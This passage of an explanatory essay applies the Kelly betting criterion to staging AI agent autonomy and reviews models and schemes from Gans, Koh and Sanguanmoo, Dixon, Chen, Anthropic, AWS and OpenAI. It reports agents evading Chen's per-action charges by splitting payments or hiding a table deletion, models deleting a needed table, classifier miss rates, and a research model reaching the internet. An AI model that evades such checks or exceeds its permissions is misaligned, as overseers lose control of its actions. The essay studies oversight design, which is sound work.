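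Waiting can also be dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI laboratory that already has hazardous systems. In the model, each increase in capability carries a risk, and so does each month spent at a given level. Slower capability research adds to the monthly risk without changing the risk of each increase, but it gives safety research more time to reduce both. To represent competition, Gan requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the laboratory. In his main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying capability. The 75% is a judgement, and if the chance starts at 25% instead, it falls to 14%.

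### Learning from use

If a system's harms appear only when people use it, people can't learn about them by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

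The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period under his model when the possible damage is four times the benefit and results in the second period count for 90% as much as results in the first.

| Prior chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Everywhere | Everywhere | 69% |
| 28% | Nowhere | Everywhere | 42% |
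| 35% | Nowhere | Everywhere | Nowhere |
| 45% | Nowhere | Nowhere | Nowhere |

If the chance that AI is harmful is 35%, adopting it everywhere loses 0.4 units on average in the first period. But AI has a 65% chance of proving harmless and yielding a full unit in the second period. That chance is worth 0.585 units today, so the trial is worthwhile if the planner can stop afterwards. When adoption is irreversible, the possibility of learning makes an optimist more careful and a moderate pessimist more willing to take risks.

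Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which researchers can find harms without any real-world use. Lab learning gives no reason to adopt sooner, and it can justify delay when adoption is irreversible. Gans expects lab learning to work less well where AI changes how people behave. For example, researchers in a lab could find that generative AI demotivates students but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years.

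In the 2026 model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer can try a system on part of the population before deciding on a full release. When the risk is uncertain enough, both the developer and a planner acting for society would run such a trial, but the developer would include more people. Afterwards, the developer would also release some systems that the planner would withdraw. They propose that a regulator first either permit release or require a limited trial, and after a trial decide whether the wider release may go ahead. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, combined compulsory trials with liability instead. The 2026 model assumes that the developer can fully reverse a release, which makes trials much safer than they would be for an AI system whose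 weights anyone can download and keep.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. A developer chooses a level of technology in each period and can never lower it. The level could represent the scale of deployment or the capability developed. The technology is either good or bad, and a higher level increases society's gain if it is good and its loss if it is bad.

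People learn more by reaching a higher level and by waiting at the same level. The two can interact, since a side effect might become visible only after both wide use and several years. The developer always knows at least as much as the regulator, and possibly much more.

If society's gain or loss is v, the developer receives g(v), where g is an increasing convex function with g(0) = 0. For example, the developer might keep every gain but bear only half of every loss, or it might receive a disproportionate share of the largest gains. In both cases, the developer prefers good technology to bad but is more willing to gamble than society is.

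The regulator could use taxes, subsidies, fixed limits or combinations of these. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an "adaptive speed limit", which sets a maximum level for each period and lets the developer choose anything up to it without charge. The regulator sets the maximum at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only what it knows, and recalculates as evidence arrives. In Gans's irreversible case with a 20% chance of harm, such a limit would be 69% in the first period, then rise to 100% if no harm appeared and stay at 69% if harm did.

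The regulator does not know what the developer might learn or exactly how its interests differ, so each policy has a lowest payoff to society across these possibilities. The paper's first theorem is that no policy has a higher minimum than the adaptive speed limit.

The proof has two parts. First, no policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator's own plan, because the developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The second, harder part is to show that the speed limit always does at least as well as that plan. A developer that goes right up to the limit follows the plan. One that stays below it must have private bad news or expect to learn something worth waiting for. Because the developer is keener to gamble than society is, anything that makes it hold back gives society an even stronger reason to hold back.

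By the same reasoning, a developer in Gans's case that bears half the damage would adopt everywhere at once, so the 69% limit constrains its expansion. If its private tests raised the estimated chance of harm to 60%, it would not adopt at all, which would be better for society.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its policy. A regulator might threaten a tax but later do better by not imposing it, and a developer that foresees this can exploit it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no other policy would do at least as well for the regulator in every case and better in some. They prove that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee against both kinds of uncertainty. Other policies can match the guarantee, but they include payments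 that the regulator would later want to change.

These results require a regulator that can observe the level of technology, enforce a limit and calculate its own best plan. They also require the developer to be overeager rather than hostile, because the proof fails for a developer that profits from the harm itself. A policy with the best guarantee may do worse on average than one that uses the regulator's knowledge of a particular developer well. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor compliance.

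### Pilots inside a single firm

A firm that buys AI faces a smaller version of the same choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), by Gaurav Tewari of the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, compares full deployment, waiting and a limited pilot. In that comparison, full deployment earns money immediately but ties the firm to today's systems, so the firm captures only part of any later improvement. Waiting costs nothing, but the firm doesn't learn from it. A pilot costs money and earns none, but it improves the firm's ability to use later systems.

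Greater uncertainty about future AI makes waiting and piloting more valuable, because the firm can still decline to deploy if progress disappoints. It doesn't change the value of deploying immediately. A pilot is worth more than waiting only if the skills it builds add more value to the later decision than the pilot costs.

In one of Tewari's numerical examples, a firm would capture only 20% of future progress. A pilot is worth 0.117 to the firm after its cost of 0.12, compared with 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for deploying now. The firm should be willing to pay up to 0.223 for the pilot. If its systems were easier to upgrade, so that it captured 80% of future progress, deploying now would be worth 0.358 and would be the best choice. Competition is also a reason to deploy earlier if the firm would lose customers by waiting.

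Tewari chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate real returns. The model also leaves out accidents and harm to outsiders. It supports pilots as a way to learn how to use AI profitably, but does not address whether pilots reveal AI's dangers.

### The option to stop

In these models, the ability to stop or change course has value, which the simple Kelly formula leaves out. Bell and Cover's 1988 paper proves that, over many rounds, the best investment in each round maximises the expected logarithm of that round's return, given everything known so far. The bettor can ignore later rounds because today's stake does not restrict tomorrow's or change what the bettor will learn. These conditions fail when an expansion of autonomy is irreversible, because it restricts later choices, or when people learn about the system by using it, because the autonomy they grant now affects what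 they will learn.

In the earlier example, the agent's failure rate was equally likely to be 0.2% or 0.8%, and the Kelly formula set exposure at 49.5% of the bankroll. This time, the organisation will learn the true rate after 100 tasks. It would then raise exposure to 79.8% if the rate is 0.2%, or cut it to 19.2% if the rate is 0.8%.

Now suppose the organisation can raise the share exposed but never lower it, and expects 900 more tasks after the first 100. If the agent proves bad, the organisation must keep the opening share for all 900. The opening share therefore applies to 100 tasks at an average failure rate of 0.5% and, with a probability of one half, to 900 more at 0.8%. Weighted by the expected number of tasks, the average failure rate is about 0.75%, and the best opening share is 24.7%, half what the ordinary formula gives.

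Learning from use can have the opposite effect. Suppose the two possible failure rates are 0.2% and 2%, again equally likely. Their average of 1.1% is above the break-even rate, so the Kelly formula sets the stake at zero, and the system does no live work that could provide evidence. A pilot of 100 tasks, each exposing 1% of the bankroll, lowers the expected logarithm of the bankroll by about 0.0012. There is a 48% chance that all 100 succeed, which would reduce the estimated failure rate to 0.45% and justify a stake of 54%. Two further tasks at that stake would be enough to offset the pilot's expected loss.

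The ordinary Kelly stake is an upper limit for granting scope that the organisation cannot take back, if evidence about the agent arrives whether or not anyone uses the agent. If evidence comes only from use, the right first stake may be larger than the formula gives, provided the organisation can still withdraw the agent when the pilot goes badly.

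## Rules for staging autonomy, proposed and in use

The Kelly criterion sets the stake from the failure rate and the odds. Successes raise the stake, failures lower it, and the criterion rules out only bets that have no edge or could lose the whole bankroll. Anyone who deploys an AI agent must likewise decide how much to expose at first, what should change that amount, and what to forbid however good the record looks. The rules in use today mostly differ from Kelly's. Two formal proposals come closer, though each leaves out part of the bet.

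### Blending an AI's advice with a fallback

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, considers an organisation that receives recommendations from both an AI system and an older process it has already validated. It acts on a weighted average of the two:

action = α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (fallback)

If α is a quarter and the AI recommends putting 60% of a fund into shares while the fallback is 40%, the fund holds 45% in shares. When the fallback is to do nothing, α is the fraction of the AI's proposed bet that the organisation places, much as in fractional Kelly.

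Dixon's policy chooses α by weighing the expected gain against penalties for risk, for straying from the fallback and for the cost of human review. It also looks ahead, because the weight chosen today affects what the organisation learns and can do later. A further penalty, multiplied by α, depends on a quantity called Belief-at-Risk:

BaR = H(1 + D)C

H measures how uncertain the organisation is about the state of the world, on a scale from zero to one. D measures how far its beliefs have moved since the last decision, and C is the average loss those beliefs imply. The AI's stated confidence has no direct effect on the weight, which did not change when Dixon varied that confidence and kept everything else fixed.

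Oddly, the formula for Belief-at-Risk can give a low figure when a loss is almost certain. Suppose an investor expects a market crash to cost 20%. If the believed chance of a crash jumps from 10% to 30%, Belief-at-Risk rises from 0.9% to 6.1%. But if the investor has settled on a 99% chance, Belief-at-Risk is only 1.6%, because almost no uncertainty remains. The other penalties have to cover that case. Dixon thinks other measures of risk could replace this formula.

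Dixon compared the policy with five simpler rules in simulated markets. One used a fixed weight. Three others set the weight by the AI's stated confidence, by its past reliability, or by a procedure modelled on guidance from American bank regulators. The fifth, Bayesian shrinkage, pulled the AI's advice strongly towards the fallback. All six had the same information. The table gives their average scores over 100 simulations.

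| Quality of the AI | Best rule | Score | Runner-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | Bayesian shrinkage | −0.0016 | Dixon's policy | −0.0022 |
| Unstable | Dixon's policy | 0.0482 | Bank-style rule | 0.0389 |
| Improving | Dixon's policy | 0.0557 | Bank-style rule | 0.0077 |
| High | Dixon's policy | 0.0472 | Bank-style rule | −0.0042 |

Shrinkage won when the AI was persistently poor, since the organisation only needed to stop relying on it. Dixon's policy won the other three cases, but those wins are less impressive than they look because the score rewards what the policy tries to maximise. On return relative to risk, a more conventional measure, the policy only tied for first with the rule of trusting the AI's stated confidence.

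In a separate set of simulations, the caution in Dixon's policy reduced returns when the AI was excellent. Following the AI without limits earned 8.9% a year, compared with 6.1% under the policy and 4.7% from the fallback alone. When a fragile AI broke down, following it lost 2.5% a year, while the policy gained 5.6%. The fallback alone gained 5.3% in that case, so the policy helped mainly by ignoring the AI in time.

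Blending suits decisions about quantities, such as how much to invest or how large a discount to offer, but not yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to delete a database.

### Charging each action to a reserve

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) deals with actions of this second kind. Software between the agent and its tools treats every action as something to insure. It estimates how much worse the result could be than under a safer default, adds a margin, and deducts the total from a fixed reserve. If the reserve is too low, the software carries out the default instead. The language model never holds the passwords to the database or payment system, so it can only propose actions.

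Chen sorts actions into seven classes and fixes the default for each in advance.

| Class | Example | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Looking up an order | Go ahead |
| Adding | Appending a log entry | Go ahead |
| Small payment | Issuing a coupon below a set cap | Go ahead |
| Changing | Updating a database row | Show the change without making it |
| Destroying | Deleting a table | Record the proposal |
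| Large payment | Issuing a refund above the cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
| Outside commitment | Emailing a customer | Pass the request to a person |

A payment that also binds a supplier counts as an outside commitment, because the commitment is the hardest part to undo. The cap on small payments does not rise with the reserve, since an organisation with plenty of money could otherwise start treating large refunds as small ones.

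The charges must be high enough to keep the total risk within a limit. If the organisation accepts a 5% chance that losses will exceed the charges at any point in 100 actions, each charge must cover its action's loss with a probability of 99.95%. The chances of a shortfall, 0.05% for each action, then add up to 5%. This limit holds even if the failures are correlated, so it is more robust than a calculation that assumes independent bets. It still depends on accurate estimates of rare, large losses.

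In Chen's system, the charge for an action stays spent even when the action succeeds, whereas a winning gambler gets the stake back with a profit. Even a perfect agent therefore exhausts its reserve eventually. The software records the unused money, which could help to set later charges, but a clean record does not increase the agent's authority. The charge also does not depend on what the action earns, so an agent could spend its reserve on a risky action worth almost nothing.

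For four settings, Chen calculated the reserve needed to let through half of the agent's proposed actions, weighted by importance. The reserves are in units of the model's assumed losses.

| Setting | Reserve needed for half of the authority | Average reserve needed for all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | 289 | 520 |
| Retail service | 576 | 400 |
| Airline service | 1,014 | 1,032 |
| Database maintenance | 6,457 | 9,602 |

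The database needed 22 times as much as the refund desk, mainly because deleting a table is much worse than paying an undeserved refund. Dividing each figure in the middle column by the one to its right shrinks the spread to less than threefold, so most of the difference reflects the size of the assumed losses. In the retail setting, half of the authority requires more than the average for everything because a few customers' cases involve much larger charges than the rest.

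Chen also tested three language models on a real database. In one task, they had to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed. With a reserve of 500, no run caused damage, because the reserve could not cover the harmful action. With 6,500 it could, and the two GPT models deleted the table in all five of their runs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five. The software prices an action but does not assess whether it is wise, so an organisation that funds a reserve large enough to cover a disastrous action has in effect approved it.

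Agents can also get around the charges if the classes are too simple. The charge for a $500 refund is 675 units, but an early version of the rules charged nothing for ten $50 coupons because each fell below the cap. Chen fixed this by adding up payments to the same customer before approving any of them. In another test, the charge for a command to delete a table was 230 units instead of 1,000 when the command was hidden inside a general-purpose database request. The software now has to translate such requests before setting the charge.

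### When users make the rules

Most people who use agents have no formula and change the settings as they gain confidence. The Claude Code users in Anthropic's study, for example, gradually gave up manual approval. This resembles increasing a stake as the track record grows, although part of the change may come from people adjusting a default they found annoying.

Some of that trust appears deserved. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But among Anthropic's business customers and developers, a person was involved in only 67% of agents' actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

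Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that users approve many requests out of habit. They accepted 97% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The company also commissioned an experiment that replaced one request per session with a plainly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier that checks each action before it runs stopped 89% of the same commands.

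The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A long uneventful run therefore made the check less reliable, although a user might have taken it as a reason to feel safe.

Suppose the agent in the running example attempts something disastrous in 2% of tasks. If a person catches 13.6% of these attempts, the failure rate is 1.7% and the Kelly stake is zero. If the classifier catches 89%, the failure rate is 0.22% and the stake is 78%. In this example, the quality of the check affects the stake more than any plausible improvement in the track record would.

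The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users, and Anthropic sells the product it was testing. In real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the classifier. This is consistent with the test results, but users had chosen their own settings and an AI model graded the harm. Even after improvements, the classifier missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to defeat it. A flaw in the classifier would also affect every user at once, whereas inattentive people make their mistakes separately.

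Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the classifier by default. Beginners now start with the autonomy that users once adopted over hundreds of sessions, relying on Anthropic's tests instead of their own experience. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude can't make progress, the software returns to manual approval. Manual approval is a weaker check than the classifier, although a user who has just seen several blocks may look more closely. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outsider. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

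### Permissions that an agent earns

Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a more systematic design, in which every agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, however well it did in testing.

| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 40 | Read and list information |
| 2 | 41 to 70 | Write; a person approves high-risk actions |
| 3 | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify; software flags unusual actions |
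| 4 | 91 to 100 | Full access; people check the records afterwards |

The score covers the last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of it, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each. To move up, an agent must score at least five points above the bottom of the next tier throughout the 50-action window. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a separate minimum or the software detects an attempt to hijack the agent.

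The minimum is necessary because an average can hide a low score. An agent with a safety score of 80 and perfect scores on everything else would average 96, just enough to enter the top tier. AWS also caps the safety score based on how often operators reject the agent's proposals. If they reject 30%, the safety score cannot exceed 70.

Fifty actions provide very little evidence for a decision about full access. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of completing 50 actions without a failure, and a 37% chance of completing 100. Even if each action were a whole task, the Kelly stake in the running example would be only 1% of the bankroll after 100 clean tasks. Waiting longer does not help, because the score counts only the last 50 actions. This short window is useful when an agent changes, because its old record should then carry little weight. AWS points out that an agent can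 be accurate on Monday and unreliable on Tuesday after a change to its instructions or model.

Under this design, any change to the agent's instructions, settings or tools triggers a new set of tests, and one unauthorised action in a simulated attack blocks the release. In live use, the software mixes in fake tasks with known correct answers, which provide evidence about the agent without putting anything at risk.

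The score does not depend on how much the agent could destroy. A score of 96 qualifies an agent for the top tier whether it works on a test copy or on the only copy of a company's accounts. An organisation would have to make that distinction itself by deciding what agents in each tier can access. AWS offers the numbers as a starting template and reports no results from using them.

### Staged access at frontier developers

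Developers of the most capable models base their main decisions on what a model could do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

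OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A Kelly bettor has reason to raise the stake after each success at an ordinary task, but success on a test of dangerous capabilities brings stricter conditions because it shows that a failure could do more damage.

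Anthropic also uses thresholds, including an early-warning threshold for automated AI research that METR examined. It uses different safeguards for different users too, as it did for the British government's tests of Claude Mythos 5.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's progress into research, internal use and public release. A model has to pass a review before each move to wider use. During research, it trains without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. If monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Staff can also halt a research job, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

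Those seconds matter because a bet lasts until the organisation can react. If a thousand copies each take one action a second, they will take 35,000 actions between the order and the halt. Noticing the problem may take much longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI was aiming in August to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. The same copies would take 1.8 million actions in that time.

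OpenAI's recent pauses show how evidence from use can lead a company to reduce a system's scope. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited use by staff exposed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks. The company's tests before deployment had missed these failures, so it suspended access and used them to design better tests. The trial resembled the reversible pilots in Gans's model, since the harm appeared only in use and the company could still withdraw the system.

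In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the largest planned run would stay on hold while the company used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. This resembles making a small bet before a larger one. But the smaller runs are informative only if the larger model behaves similarly.

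There was a further pause from 20 September to 1 October, when OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Under the Kelly formula, a failure that did little harm would still lower the estimated reliability but would not normally reduce the stake to zero. A complete halt makes more sense if the failure shows that a barrier is missing, because the possible loss is then unknown.

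### Why developers don't count successes

Counting failures works badly for the kind these policies are meant to prevent, because they are too rare to show up in any practical number of tests and because a model's clean record may not carry over to a more capable one.

A capability test avoids some of these problems because it helps to measure the stake before anything real is exposed. The developer must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that documents of this kind should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of older industries will be hard, because each new level of capability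 brings new complexity.

Such an argument can include evidence that a count cannot, such as how the barriers work or what researchers found inside the model. It also leaves much more to judgement. Two people with the same record and the same prior will calculate the same Kelly stake, but they can easily disagree about whether a risk has been "sufficiently" reduced. The company that decides this also profits from the release. Outsiders may accept its conclusion but not its argument, as METR did with Anthropic.

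Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view and notes that market pressure will partly determine how long companies wait. An outside limit, such as Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, would reduce that pressure, but the regulator would find the evidence just as hard to judge.

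Developers may also grant some of the widest permissions before release, for example by having a model help write the code for its successor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated under Californian and European law, applies to models that the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

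### Models that know the formula and don't use it

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether an agent could apply the Kelly criterion to itself. It put five models from early 2026 through a simulated season of betting on English football. The models received past results, player statistics and real bookmakers' odds, and had to grow their bankroll as fast as possible. After each day of matches, their reward was the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, the quantity the Kelly criterion maximises.

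Each of the five models played the season five times with a bankroll scaled to £100,000. All five models lost money on average, with mean losses ranging from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended with nothing.

Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but in nine runs the model placed bets without any principled method, and in seven it wrote code for the Kelly formula and never ran it. In one of these, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount but repeatedly failed to format the betting command correctly. It eventually accidentally bet about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on a single match.

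Poor staking made the losses worse, but the main cause was poor prediction. For a Kelly bettor facing fair odds, the growth rate is

D(truth, market) − D(truth, bettor)

where D measures how far a set of probabilities lies from the true ones. The bettor's money grows only if the bettor's estimates are closer to the truth than the market's. A gambler who wrongly believes that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time stakes 20% at even money and loses about 2% per flip, roughly what the same stake would earn if the belief were true. The models' estimates were worse than the bookmakers', who also took a margin of about 5%.

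The rules required at least one bet on each day of matches but allowed penny bets, so a model without an edge could have kept nearly all its money. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it could not beat the market and bet pennies for the rest of the season. Most others relied on a profit they had found in past data. An agent that helps decide its own scope could likewise overestimate its reliability from past results.

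Newer models may well do better, but an organisation does not have to rely on that. If the betting tool had refused any stake above 5% of the bankroll, Kimi K2.5 could not have made its accidental bet, and losing half the money would have taken at least 14 losing bets in a row. Such a cap gives people time to notice that the agent is losing, though it cannot make a bad bet good. Chen and AWS both enforce their limits in software that the agent does not control, and the same approach would suit a Kelly stake.

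### The rules compared

| Rule | What sets the stake | What raises it | What lowers it | What it forbids whatever the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly criterion | Failure rate and odds | Successes | Failures | Bets with no edge or a chance of total loss |
| Dixon's blending | Expected gain, minus penalties for risk and uncertainty | Better evidence from the AI | Uncertain, unstable or alarming beliefs | Actions outside an approved set |
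| Chen's reserve | The charge for each action and the reserve left | A larger reserve | Every charged action, even a successful one | Nothing, if the reserve is large enough |
| Anthropic's auto mode | The user's settings and a check on each action | The user's choice | Repeated blocks | Sending code or secrets to outsiders |
| AWS's tiers | A score over the last 50 actions | Sustained high scores | A low safety score or a detected attack | Releasing a version that fails a simulated attack |
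| OpenAI's staged access | Dangerous capabilities and stage of use | Safeguards and reviews | Incidents and newly found failures | Deploying a "High" model without sufficient safeguards |
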